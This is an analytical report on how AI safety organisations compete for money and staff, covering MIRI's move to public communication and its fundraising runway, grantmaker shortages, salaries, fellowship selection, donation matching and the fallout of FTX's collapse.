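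In the fund's 2026 round, some applications that its evaluators recommended did not go ahead, and the fund asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The panel could not approve or reject them. Its known members include FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, both of which have received support from the fund. A controversial group may therefore need more than one enthusiastic evaluator, and the panel may include its potential competitors.

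Violence by a supporter, or by someone who only spent time in a campaign's online spaces, can also damage the campaign. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says he had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. No funder in these sources says it withheld money from PauseAI because of the attack, but a cautious foundation could worry about being linked to a future one.

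Disputes inside a movement create another risk. PauseAI's global and American organisations split acrimoniously in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten. A donor who likes their shared message now has to choose one of them or a third group, StopTheRace.

Large gifts can also make a grassroots campaign look less genuine. A campaign called Irreplaceable offered student organisers $2,000 a week to help plan walkouts at more than 100 colleges, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. A critic cited in the article called this astroturfing, which means presenting a centrally funded campaign as spontaneous. Protos is openly hostile to effective altruism, and paying organisers is normal in politics, but the campaign had not named its donors, which made the accusation harder to answer.

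In Washington, the problem may be too much money for too few organisations. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of advocacy groups could use large gifts from newly rich AI employees, and that these groups have strong incentives to protect their position. Giving them all the money could provoke opponents and make politicians suspicious of the whole subject, so Leicht wants donors to build a wider range of groups. On this view, established communicators could be overfunded while grassroots groups outside Washington remain short of money.

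### Why private investigation weakens the advantage of publicity

Most large donors don't have to rely on what an organisation publishes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, says dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. Most of that money depends on a very small number of advisers who can find and check funding opportunities. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

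That is over 16 times what MIRI's roughly 350 donors gave in its 2025 appeal. Coefficient wanted people to apply, so it had a reason to stress the job's influence. But even if one grantmaker directed only a tenth of that sum, it would still be more than those donors gave.

Private questioning helps organisations whose research is useful but hard to describe. Researchers still have to explain their work clearly, but they only need to satisfy a few informed people and do not need a slogan or a large audience.

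Private funders can also decide very quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after their first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This speed lets a promising research group grow without a public appeal, but it gives grantmakers less time to notice a weak idea behind a confident explanation.

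Public communication can influence these donors indirectly. A book or interview may persuade a rich person to worry about AI, and an adviser may then recommend funding research. In the contest model, the communicator would pay to enlarge the pool of money and the research organisation would receive the increase. Research organisations could therefore gain from rivals' publicity while spending little on publicity themselves.

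The advantage is weaker for a research organisation without contacts among funders. Publicity may matter to such a group mainly as a way to get a first meeting with a funder, even if it brings in few small donations.

### Did donors push MIRI into communication?

MIRI is the clearest example of a research organisation that became a communicator. It mainly did technical research until about 2022. MIRI (2025) says it switched to communication because companies racing to build superintelligent AI had put humanity on course for disaster. It now wants governments to agree to stop that race.

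In its December 2020 strategy update, MIRI also reported limited progress in the research directions it had started in 2017 and said it was considering changes. An organisation that doubts its research will succeed in time has a reason to spend its money on persuading others to slow down, whatever its donors think.

MIRI now budgets more for outreach than for research. Its median forecast for 2026 has $3.2 million for outreach (about 40% of the total), $2.3 million for research (28%) and $2.6 million for operations. Most of the research is about governance, such as how governments could verify that nobody was secretly training a dangerous model. MIRI continues only a small amount of technical work on making AI systems safe.

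Donor pressure was probably not the main reason MIRI changed its strategy. MIRI received so much support in 2020 and 2021 that it ran no public fundraiser for the next several years, and it made the change during that period. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, with the lowest figure in 2022, after it had chosen to scale back. A sudden shortage of money therefore does not seem to have forced the change.

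MIRI also took a financial risk by changing, since its former donors might not have funded the new work. Many did give in 2025, but they had not necessarily asked for the change.

It is harder to rule out that a few large donors privately encouraged the change, or that MIRI's leaders expected a plain warning to attract more support than mathematics. But Salamon argued that insecure funding pushes researchers towards work that is easy to explain, and MIRI made its largest move in that direction when its funding was unusually secure.

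Large funders may have more influence on other organisations' plans. Coefficient Giving encouraged some groups to propose larger budgets, and its staff now look for founders to start projects from a list of ideas. This can help researchers do work they already consider important, but it can also lead them to choose the projects Coefficient finds exciting. Readers can rarely tell from a published grant which happened.

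Organisations may also avoid criticising their donors. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that researchers hold back criticism of Anthropic because they fear losing future funding or jobs. The newsletter exaggerates when it calls Anthropic's leaders nearly the only funders of the field, since Coefficient and Tallinn supply much of the current money.

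The fear could still affect behaviour, but some researchers may think Anthropic behaves better than its competitors. The Center for AI Safety itself organised a statement criticising the company, and more than 1,000 people signed it. To tell fear from agreement, someone would have to compare what researchers say publicly with what they say when a donor cannot identify them.

### What does communication achieve for the money?

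Cost per viewer is the easiest measure of communication, but it is weak evidence of results. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared makers of AI safety videos by "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" per dollar. They estimated how many minutes people watched and multiplied the total by weights for the audience, how accurately the video conveyed its message, and how closely that message matched what they considered important about AI safety. They then divided by the cost of making the videos.

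Suppose 100,000 people watch an average of eight minutes of a video that cost $20,000. That gives 800,000 minutes, or 40 minutes per dollar. If the evaluator weights the audience at 1 and each of the other two qualities at 0.5, the adjusted figure is 10 minutes per dollar. Raising the audience weight to 4, perhaps because many viewers work in government, would bring it back to 40. These invented numbers show how heavily the ranking can depend on judgement.

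The measure helps identify expensive videos that reach almost nobody. It cannot measure whether viewers changed their minds, remembered the argument or acted on it. It also describes the average cost of past videos, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar would buy. A channel with one surprise success could look excellent even if its next video attracts few people.

A better study would measure the video's effect rather than the size of its audience. It would randomly assign people to watch either the video or something unrelated, then ask both groups about AI several weeks later. It could also record whether they wrote to a representative or joined a campaign. Such a study would cost more, and its results might not apply to people who choose the video themselves.

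MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, and its leaders' appearances received millions of views. Two million views would have cost MIRI at most $3.55 each, even if all of that money had paid for them. This figure doesn't show how many viewers were new to the subject or were persuaded. MIRI wanted to hire someone to measure which messages worked but had not yet done so.

The publicity did not immediately pay for itself in donations. New donors gave roughly a fifth as much in the 2025 appeal as MIRI planned to spend on outreach the following year. But MIRI mainly wanted political action, so donations are only part of the return.

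There is some evidence of political effects. According to thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In autumn 2026, a meeting planned with one member of Congress grew to about six as others came in with questions. MIRI also says several members told it that the book had helped their thinking.

These accounts come mostly from people who wanted the campaign to succeed. The larger meeting also followed the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, which could have drawn lawmakers even without any book. Earlier communication may have helped them understand the news, but nobody can tell how much from the high attendance.

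MIRI's proposed march on Washington will go ahead only if 100,000 people promise to attend. Promising to attend takes more effort than watching a video, and attending takes even more, so turnout would be better evidence of public commitment than another million views, although it would not show that the march changed a law.

### Do organisations specialise instead of displacing each other?

Competition can lead organisations to divide up the work. In *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries* (2008), Sarah Soule and Brayden King studied American protest groups in the peace, women's and environmental movements. They found that groups facing more competition tended to have a narrower range of tactics and goals.

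Many AI safety organisations may not be competing for the same money, because they do different work. Redwood studies how to control untrustworthy systems, Epoch collects data on AI progress, and PauseAI organises protests. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies may develop AI. Donors who want to fund protests and foundations that want to fund difficult experiments have little reason to support the same organisations.

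Specialists can also help each other. A campaigner may use a research group's findings, and public pressure gives policymakers a reason to read them. Pull the Plug and PauseAI worked together in London despite their different demands. Money for one group can therefore make another's work more useful, which the simple contest model leaves out.

But Soule and King also found that specialised groups were less likely to survive unless a few organisations dominated their movement. A large organisation that tries to appeal to everyone can leave room for a smaller one with a particular purpose. In a movement without dominant organisations, a specialist has fewer other sources of support when its supporters lose interest.

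AI safety's funding is highly concentrated, but its organisations may not be. Soule and King measured concentration among protest groups, not among their funders. A dominant funder like Coefficient could make specialists less secure, because several groups doing different work might lose their income at once. The study also covered protest groups with public supporters, so its findings on survival may not apply to a research institute that depends on one foundation's grants.

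Competition is likely to be strongest among organisations that do nearly the same thing. PauseAI Global, PauseAI US and StopTheRace all want people who will protest against rapid AI development. Resolution and Redwood may want the same foundation grant, and both need researchers who could earn far more at an AI company, but they compete less for protesters' donations.

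## Who wins the competition for people?

AI safety organisations get plenty of applications from people early in their careers. They compete hardest for experienced people who can lead research, run an organisation or judge grant proposals. AI companies can probably pay these people the most. Public concern seems to bring in more applicants, but employers still struggle to fill senior posts.

### The rival employers

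Geoffrey Irving has worked for three kinds of employer that compete for safety researchers. He was a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom Reed, who interviewed him. He now leads Resolution, a nonprofit that has Coefficient's largest AI safety grant and is looking for researchers.

Government employers often have fewer candidates to choose from. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, notes that some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. For-profit safety firms can offer shares, which nonprofits cannot. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start organisations in AI safety and related fields, makes venture investments of up to $5 million and sometimes much more, according to Manifund.

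Funders compete for the same people they want their grantees to hire. Manifund's estimates for thirteen funders add up to about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, 75 of them at Coefficient. Zurek cites an estimate of only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide. The figures probably differ because Manifund also counts support staff. Coefficient routinely hires fewer grantmakers per round than it planned. In May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

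Funders also recruit from each other. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI for disease prevention (The Next Web, 2026). In July 2026 Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, also left for the OpenAI Foundation. By November Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced any recipients from its three AI safety calls of 2026, although decisions on two were due in the summer. The delay may have had other causes, but losing one person can slow a small grantmaking team.

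### How many people work on AI safety?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed recent count, estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, a measure that counts two half-time workers as one. The author listed every organisation they could find that focused on AI safety or contributed significantly to it, and estimated the number of staff.

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Implied yearly growth |
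|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical work, such as governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

Non-technical work grew from a quarter of the field to 45%, which suggests that technical research has lost share of the field's staff while doubling in size. The non-technical category combines communicators with governance researchers, so it doesn't show how many people are now paid campaigners.

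One reader objected that the count missed dozens of organisations, and the author agreed to add the ones the reader had listed. If each count missed 200 people, the field grew from 600 to 1,300, and its annual growth rate was 29% instead of 40%.

BlueDot gives higher figures without explaining how it reached them. Its *Startup studio*, written when the organisation had five staff, put the field at about 2,000 full-time people. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, spoke of "something like two to three thousand people" on BlueDot's podcast. The difference between 1,100 and 2,000 probably reflects different definitions more than growth. Zurek found no reliable estimate for 2026.

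BlueDot wants 100,000 people in the field by 2030. To get there from 2,000, the workforce would have to more than double every year for five years. If it grew 40% a year, it would have fewer than 11,000 people by 2030.

### What do the jobs pay?

Nonprofit pay varies widely by role. The table combines openings and stipends that Manifund lists, a recruiter's advertisement (Jack & Jill, *Head of Talent*), and the terms of a training fellowship from MATS (2026).

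| Employer | Role | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Corp | Software engineer | $250,000–350,000 a year |
| BlueDot | Head of talent | $150,000–200,000 a year |
| Schmidt Sciences | AI fellow in residence | $160,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Corp | Product manager | $100,000–150,000 a year |
| MATS | Research fellow, ten weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |

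These postings cover only nonprofits, and most are for different jobs. A fair comparison would total the salary, bonus, pension and shares for one job, such as research engineer, at a company, a government institute and a nonprofit. It would also account for differences in tax, living costs and access to computing power.

BlueDot's *Work with us* says it benchmarks its salaries against San Francisco technology pay. But the recruiter's advertisement says the head of talent must persuade candidates to choose the mission over "massive corporate salaries". Both can be true if BlueDot matches ordinary technology salaries and the leading AI companies pay far more, or if much of those companies' pay is in shares.

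A nonprofit can match a company's salary and still pay much less overall if the company also offers shares. In an invented example, both pay an engineer a salary of $300,000 a year, and the company adds shares worth $900,000 that the engineer earns over four years. The shares add $225,000 a year, for a total of $525,000, so the nonprofit pays little more than half as much. If the share price triples, the company's total rises to $975,000 and the nonprofit pays less than a third as much. If the price halves, the engineer at the company still receives $412,500.

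A nonprofit may get some of this money back as a donation. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an appeal by a research group that studies how society could manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, budgeted $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff in 2026. That is around $317,000 per person, including overheads, so an early Anthropic employee's matched pledge of 1,000 shares could fund a post there for a year. But the donation does little for an organisation that mainly needed that employee to lead a team.

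### Does public concern bring in new staff?

People worried about AI usually have to learn about the field, get onto a training programme or past a recruiter, and find a suitable post before they can work in AI safety. Public concern probably affects mainly how many people start.

BlueDot's course numbers rose before the incidents of 2026. Its *About us* page lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. The total has since passed 10,000, which implies at least 5,200 people in 2025 and 2026 together, or about 2,600 a year. The largest known increase was in 2024, when Pew's measure of public concern was flat. Enrolment also depends on how many places BlueDot offers. It added courses in AI governance and biosecurity in 2023 and began running courses monthly in 2025.

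Interviews give more direct evidence of a link. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on conversations with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, in fields including law, government, healthcare and technology. Five interviewees said that public discussion of AI risk was now reaching people well outside the existing community, while job losses in government, nonprofits and large technology companies had left experienced people looking for work. At least three of the professionals had given up stable, well-paid jobs to try to enter AI safety.

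Most of the professionals had responded to an earlier article by the same interviewers, so they were already interested in AI safety careers. Their accounts suggest that public concern reaches some experienced people, but cannot show how many. Job losses could also explain part of the increase.

Competition for training places is intense. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's research fellowship in summer 2026, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* (2026). MATS made about 120 offers, roughly one for every 18 applicants, and 108 people accepted. Many research fellowships accept less than 3% of applicants. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete a fellowship in 2026.

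That is about as many people as BlueDot thinks work in the whole field. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. If 80% of 2,000 fellows tried to do the same, 1,600 would be looking for jobs. A field of 2,500 growing by 40% a year would create 1,000 jobs, and experienced recruits would take some of them. The real gap may be smaller, because some people complete more than one fellowship, and Zurek doubts that other programmes do as well as MATS.

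Some trainees do find permanent work. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. It considers itself the main route into the field for a very large fraction of them.

### Where do people who leave AI companies go?

At least two people publicly left AI companies in autumn 2026 because of concerns about AI. Coxon left Anthropic, and Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. His resignation statement, as quoted by thezvi, doesn't mention a new employer.

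A resignation adds to the supply of safety staff only if the person takes a safety job. O'Callahan may have useful skills, since Zurek lists AI hardware knowledge among the specialisms policy groups want. But a well-paid engineer may prefer to rest, speak publicly, or join a company that does something else. Two departures are too few to show whether concern is moving people from AI companies to safety organisations.

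Irving's path shows that such moves happen, though his began before the events of 2026. Coefficient Giving thinks many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. More of them may be able to afford this in spring 2027, when Anthropic employees will be able to sell far more of their shares. Newly rich people can accept a nonprofit salary more easily, but they can also stop working.

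### Why do posts stay empty when hundreds apply?

One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects job. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, hiring managers also describe good candidates, and one manager regularly found at least 20 per round who seemed ready to advance. Yet jobs in the field often stay unfilled for months.

Recruiters told the interviewers about AI-written applications, and one met candidates who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs. Another organisation found that people with impressive operational backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well. CVs are therefore a weak guide to ability, and recruiters report spending only 30 seconds to about five minutes on each one.

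Employers can also make it hard for capable outsiders to get hired. One senior professional applying for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Someone with 20 years' experience in public health could fail such a test and still be good at the job.

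Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. That can make sense for an organisation with six staff, where one bad appointment affects everyone. But organisations that expect dangerous AI within a few years should also count the work lost while a post is empty. If hiring a manager would let three researchers start six months earlier, leaving the post empty for those six months loses a year and a half of research.

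Training programmes mainly select researchers. MATS scored applicants to its summer 2026 empirical track with a formula that weighted research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. An applicant who scored 90 for research, 80 for technical execution and 40 for soft skills would get 79 points, while one who scored 70, 70 and 100 would get 74.5, even though the second might be the better manager.

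The formula also discounted research experience from other fields. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the projects on offer, so a score of 90 counted as 54 and the applicant's overall score fell by 18 points. This is reasonable for a short research placement, but many experienced newcomers would score poorly. MATS has since added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

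New researchers need supervision, and experienced supervisors are scarce. According to Zurek, organisations respond by choosing juniors who can already work alone, and research managers are especially hard to find, even though they do not need to be great researchers themselves. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 57 mentors for 98 fellows, with 115 people having applied to be mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 100 mentors for 120 fellows a year later. People willing to mentor for a summer may therefore be easier to find than people willing to manage a team all year.

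Senior operations staff are also scarce, because organisations want people who understand both AI safety and management. Candidates from inside the community tend to be junior, while experienced outsiders often aren't committed to the cause. Without a head of operations, an organisation can be unable to hire researchers even when it has the money. Zurek bases these points partly on five unpublished interviews, and had been involved in AI safety for only four months when the review came out. But recruiters in the other set of interviews describe similar problems.

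The needs of AI companies are changing too. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Robert Wiblin that his safety team used to struggle mainly to find the best approach, and now struggles to get obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation. People who are good at that can also help a nonprofit grow.

A commenter on Coefficient's recruitment post questioned whether grantmakers were as scarce as it claimed. They had stopped urging friends to answer such appeals because thousands of capable people might apply and all be told they were unsuitable. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the post, replied that general grantmaking jobs often suit recent graduates, but that Coefficient can hire only so many before it needs more managers. Another commenter noted that the recent graduates he gave as examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford, and an employer can be short of suitable people partly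 because it searches within a narrow group.

### Do grants create new staff or raise their price?

Funders now spend heavily on finding and training people. BlueDot's career transition grants generally start at $20,000. An application takes about 45 minutes and a decision about 12 days. In September 2026 Coefficient transferred its career-change programme to BlueDot, with a grant to support it.

Most of BlueDot's grants are for less than $20,000. By Manifund's count, BlueDot had awarded 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million by November, an average of about $7,200. That can pay for a course, a trip or a short project, but few people could live on it for a year while changing careers. BlueDot's own total is $12.6 million, which may include a newer programme that Manifund leaves out. The number of recipients who later took full-time safety jobs would be a better measure of success than either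 total.

BlueDot also competes for the kind of staff it hopes to train. As it grows towards 50 employees, it needs the kind of operations and programme staff that other groups cannot find. In October it published the article *If you are awesome at technical work, do talent*. The field gains if BlueDot's programmes produce many more researchers and managers than it employs, but in the short run it takes capable people away from other organisations.

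Coefficient Giving has given about $13 million to 28 other groups that help people change careers. It says it received so many good applications that it funded far more than it had planned.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes "top talent" as the bottleneck to progress. Coefficient is looking for founders through talent scouts, pitch days and workshops, and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful one. It wants people who care more about solving problems than about making large profits, which should exclude some people who would leave an AI company only for similar pay.

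Whether this spending adds people depends on how many more will do the work when pay rises. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage increase in available workers when pay rises by 1%. Suppose 100 people can lead research, each earns $300,000, and funders then double the total budget for their pay from $30 million to $60 million.

| Elasticity of supply | New pay | People employed | Increase in people |
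|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600,000 | 100 | 0% |
| 0.5 | $476,000 | 126 | 26% |
| 2 | $378,000 | 159 | 59% |

If nobody new can do the job, all the extra money goes into higher pay for the same 100 people. At an elasticity of 0.5, twice the money buys about a quarter more leaders. The model assumes that everyone is equally good and that employers spend the whole budget. It also leaves out training, which can make more people available at any given salary, but only after some years.

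The supply of junior researchers already looks large, so employers could hire more of them without raising pay much if they had the managers to supervise them. Extra money probably raises pay more for senior people, at least for now. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries "to compete for top talent", which can move researchers between employers without adding any to the field.

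Such moves can still do good. A researcher who leaves an AI company's product team for a safety nonprofit adds a person to safety work. If they leave the company's safety team instead, the number of people working on safety stays the same, but the field gains an organisation, and independence may let them publish findings that the company would not. If they leave another nonprofit, the benefit depends on whether the new project is better than the old one.

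Higher pay could also attract people who never considered safety work because they could not afford it. The professionals interviewed were often supporting families, and several spent hundreds of unpaid hours on applications. For them, a grant that covers six months of living costs could matter more than a higher salary in a job they do not yet have.

### Do well-known communicators recruit better?

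The available evidence does not show that lesser-known research groups struggle to find good applicants, although famous organisations should attract more applicants. Forethought, which is much less well known than MIRI, was impressed by the people who applied for its research posts in late 2025. It expected to hire at least three and feared that a lack of money would stop it from hiring as many as it wanted. Its larger budget would have paid for about three more staff for roughly $1 million a year.

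Coefficient could offer grantmakers control of tens of millions of dollars, but still had too few applicants by its original deadline. Its reputation may have discouraged people who assumed they had no chance. The type of job may also have mattered, because many people train as researchers and want research posts, while few plan a career in grantmaking. A fair test would compare applications for the same kind of job, such as head of operations, at a communicator and a research group offering similar pay.

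Communicators have a clearer advantage with volunteers. PauseAI's stipends for ten volunteers would barely cover a few weeks of one Survival and Flourishing Corp engineer's salary. Public concern adds people to a campaign much faster than to a research group, because a worried person can help organise a protest after little training, while a new researcher may need years of it.

For jobs that require knowledge of the field, personal contacts may matter more than fame. Zurek thinks connections are the most promising way for generalists to get such jobs, since few programmes train generalists. That favours established campaigns and research groups, and makes it harder for a new campaign or a small research group outside the main cities to find staff.

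### Do research groups become companies to pay their staff?

A nonprofit that becomes a company can offer its staff shares, so pay is a plausible reason to convert. But it also gains access to investors and may find it easier to sell its work. An AI company might pay for testing or security tools, for example, and that income could end the group's dependence on a few foundations.

Large grants weaken the argument that nonprofits need to become for-profit to compete on pay. Coefficient will fund higher salaries, so some nonprofits can improve their offers without converting, though they still cannot offer a chance of becoming very rich. To judge whether a particular group converted to compete for staff, one would need to know whether employees received shares and whether fewer candidates rejected its offers afterwards.

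Some founders can avoid the question by starting as a company. BlueDot funds some for-profits and, with Entrepreneurs First, runs a programme that offers fellowships and investments to people who want to start AI safety businesses. But a company that depends on sales to AI developers may have to please them, so better pay could come with less freedom to criticise them.

### Is the field still short of people?

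In 2016 Cotton-Barratt thought the newer AI safety groups lacked people more than money, while MIRI had potential recruits it could not afford. The same split exists today. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, but Forethought was not sure it had enough money to hire all its good candidates. A large funder mostly sees projects that have nobody to run them, while a small research group is more aware of the limits of its own budget.

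By 2023 some people in the field argued that it needed many more organisations. Employers were rejecting candidates who could have contributed within months, and the existing groups were growing too slowly to take them on. If a new organisation failed, its staff would have gained experience and could move elsewhere, so the risk of starting one seemed small. Supporters accepted that mentors were scarce but thought junior researchers could learn to lead by doing it.

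The large number of rejected fellows and applicants still supports that argument, and Project Tailwind acts on it. But the field loses more from a failed organisation if its founder was one of the few people who could have managed researchers elsewhere. A group of capable juniors may also make slow progress if nobody experienced has time to help them.

Founders may not even be scarce. Zurek found only anecdotes, guessed that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, and thought there might be enough potential founders but too little support for them. Coefficient should learn more from its search. If it finds strong founders outside the existing community, the shortage was partly a failure to look for them. If most come from Redwood, METR or similar groups, each new organisation will leave an existing one with a senior post to fill.

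## Does relying on public fundraisers make an organisation less secure?

Organisations that depend on public appeals are usually less secure than those with committed grants, because they have to plan salaries before they know what an appeal will raise. But large funders go bankrupt, change priorities and withdraw grants, and a group that depends on one can lose most of its income at once. MIRI has published its reserves, its budget and the results of its last appeal, which show how much each kind of donor contributed.

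### How MIRI's runway grew

MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserves if it raised nothing more. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, so the money would have lasted 15 months. It wanted two years' spending in reserve, or $16 million, which left a gap of $6 million.

The December appeal and its match closed $3.4 million of the gap. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and soon after, Moskovitz gave $10 million. The table adds each sum to the expected reserves. MIRI thought spending could exceed $10 million a year if it grew quickly, so the last column shows that case.

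| Stage | Reserves | Runway at $8 million a year | Runway at $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the appeal | $10.0 million | 15 months | 12 months |
| After the appeal and match | $13.4 million | 20 months | 16 months |
| After the anonymous gift | $16.3 million | 24 months | 20 months |
| After Moskovitz's gift | $26.3 million | 39 months | 32 months |

These figures are approximate. MIRI says the donations roughly tripled its reserves, while the table shows a 2.6-fold increase. If the reserves exactly tripled, MIRI started with about $8 million and ended with enough for three years at the median budget. All these estimates assume no other income.

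Moskovitz's single gift was more than five times the $1.8 million that about 350 people gave in December. His gift added 15 months of runway, while the December donations added less than three months, or five with matching funds.

The appeal may still have helped bring in the large gifts. The anonymous donor offered the $2.9 million so that the fundraiser would reach its goal, and the published target made it easy to see how much MIRI still needed. MIRI does not explain what prompted Moskovitz's gift. If neither had given, MIRI would have had 20 months of runway and would have expected to spend much of 2026 raising money.

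### Why appeals make planning difficult

Most of MIRI's donations arrived in the last week of the year, so it had to plan for 2026 without knowing what it could afford. When the appeal opened, MIRI could not say whether it would add one or two people to its communications team or many more.

Cheques, employers' matching gifts and payments from donor-advised funds kept reaching MIRI in the first months of 2026. It had only a rough total in January and was still updating the figures in late April.

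Appeals also take staff time. Suppose two senior people, each costing $200,000 a year, spend three months on an appeal that raises $500,000. Their time costs $100,000, a fifth of the money raised, and they do no other work in those months. Applying for a foundation grant takes time too, but the same effort may bring in several years' income.

Changes in donors' wealth add another risk. MIRI thinks falling cryptocurrency prices may have reduced the donations it received in late 2025. Employees who hold shares in AI companies could become a similarly uneven source of income after Anthropic's flotation. An organisation that hires during a boom may later see many of its donors become poorer in the same month.

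A matching grant can increase what an organisation loses when a fundraiser falls short. By Christmas, donors had given MIRI $514,853, so about two-thirds of its $1.6 million match was still unclaimed. Because the match was 1:1, each dollar donors did not give would have cost MIRI two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $1,392,000 of the $1.6 million as a matching pledge and $215,000 as an earlier grant, so slightly less may have been at risk than MIRI's description suggests.

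The fund matches partial amounts, so MIRI would not have lost all the matching money by missing the target. An organisation must claim at least $10,000 of matching money in a quarter and send the fund copies of its donor acknowledgements. The pledges are non-binding, so a funder can decline to pay if checks reveal a problem.

MIRI had the largest of the 29 matching pledges in the 2025 round and one of the four earliest deadlines, 31 December. The other 25 organisations had until at least March 2026. A later deadline gives an organisation more chances to recover from a weak appeal, but MIRI's fell at the end of the American tax year, when many donors give.

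Matches are less risky for organisations that already have large funders. FAR.AI had to raise almost $2.9 million to collect its full $719,000 match, because it chose a rate of 25 cents per dollar. But the fund accepts foundation grants as outside money, and FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. FAR.AI could probably claim the whole match without a public appeal if enough of that money arrived before the deadline.

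### Would the large donor have given anyway?

Critics of matching say that large donors often promise money they would have given anyway. The article *the counterfactual validity of donation matching* describes an extreme case. A foundation matches small donations 1:1 but also tops up the charity's total to $5 million if it falls short. If you give $100, the foundation adds a $100 match and cuts its top-up by $200. The charity ends up with the same amount, and the foundation spends $100 less.

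Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's pledge to MIRI, by contrast, unclaimed matching money goes back to Tallinn, so each dollar donors gave should have brought MIRI a second one until they reached the limit. But Tallinn can give the returned money to another AI safety group or save it for a later round, so the match can double a gift's value to MIRI without doubling what the field receives.

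Donors should care about the match if they think MIRI is a much better use of Tallinn's next dollar than whatever he would fund instead, but they can ignore it if they trust him to find an equally good use for the money.

It is also unclear how much MIRI would have received as an ordinary grant. A part-time staff member at the Survival and Flourishing Fund guessed that it would have been less, but not a lot less. The fund estimates how much value a grant will add, including the outside donations needed to claim the match. If including those donations makes the grant worth 1.2 times as much, the fund's algorithm multiplies every evaluator's valuation of the group by 1.2. A group that refuses a match may therefore get less.

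That calculation is only as accurate as the numbers people enter. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by an evaluator in the fund's 2026 round, argues that applicants cannot predict the effect of accepting a match. It also says that several evaluators probably left the matching settings at their default values, so the recommendations may not reflect what those evaluators wanted.

The fund says it wants matching to make its grantees more robust and independent. A match may do that over several years, if it helps an organisation find donors who keep giving. In the first year it does the opposite, because the amount the large donor gives depends on how much small donors give.

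Suppose a funder could either give a group $1 million outright or match public donations up to $1.2 million. If the public gives $1.2 million, the group ends up with $2.4 million under the match, $200,000 more than the $2.2 million it would have with the grant. If the public gives only $400,000, the group ends up with $800,000 under the match, $600,000 less than the $1.4 million it would have with the grant.

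*A simple idea for making donation matching counterfactual* proposes that the funder lock cryptocurrency in a program that pays the charity only if somebody matches it before a deadline, and otherwise destroys the money. Donors could then be sure that the charity would not have received the funder's money without their gift. But a failed appeal would waste money that another AI safety group could have used, so a funder who cares about the field has good reason to refuse.

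### When large funders fail or withdraw

The worst failure of a large funder in this field followed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had opened that February and planned to give away at least $100 million within the year, much of it for work on catastrophic risks. As the exchange failed, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

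Even grantees that had saved their FTX money as a reserve could lose it, because the bankrupt company's managers tried to recover past donations for its creditors. They sought information about $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return nearly $27 million.

Other funders reacted in different ways. Open Philanthropy, whose main donors had already lost much of their wealth that year as Meta's shares fell, paused most new grants for work on long-term risks. But SFF distributed $21 million in the first half of 2023, twice its estimate and more than in all of 2022. This may have helped some former FTX grantees, though the total does not show how much they received.

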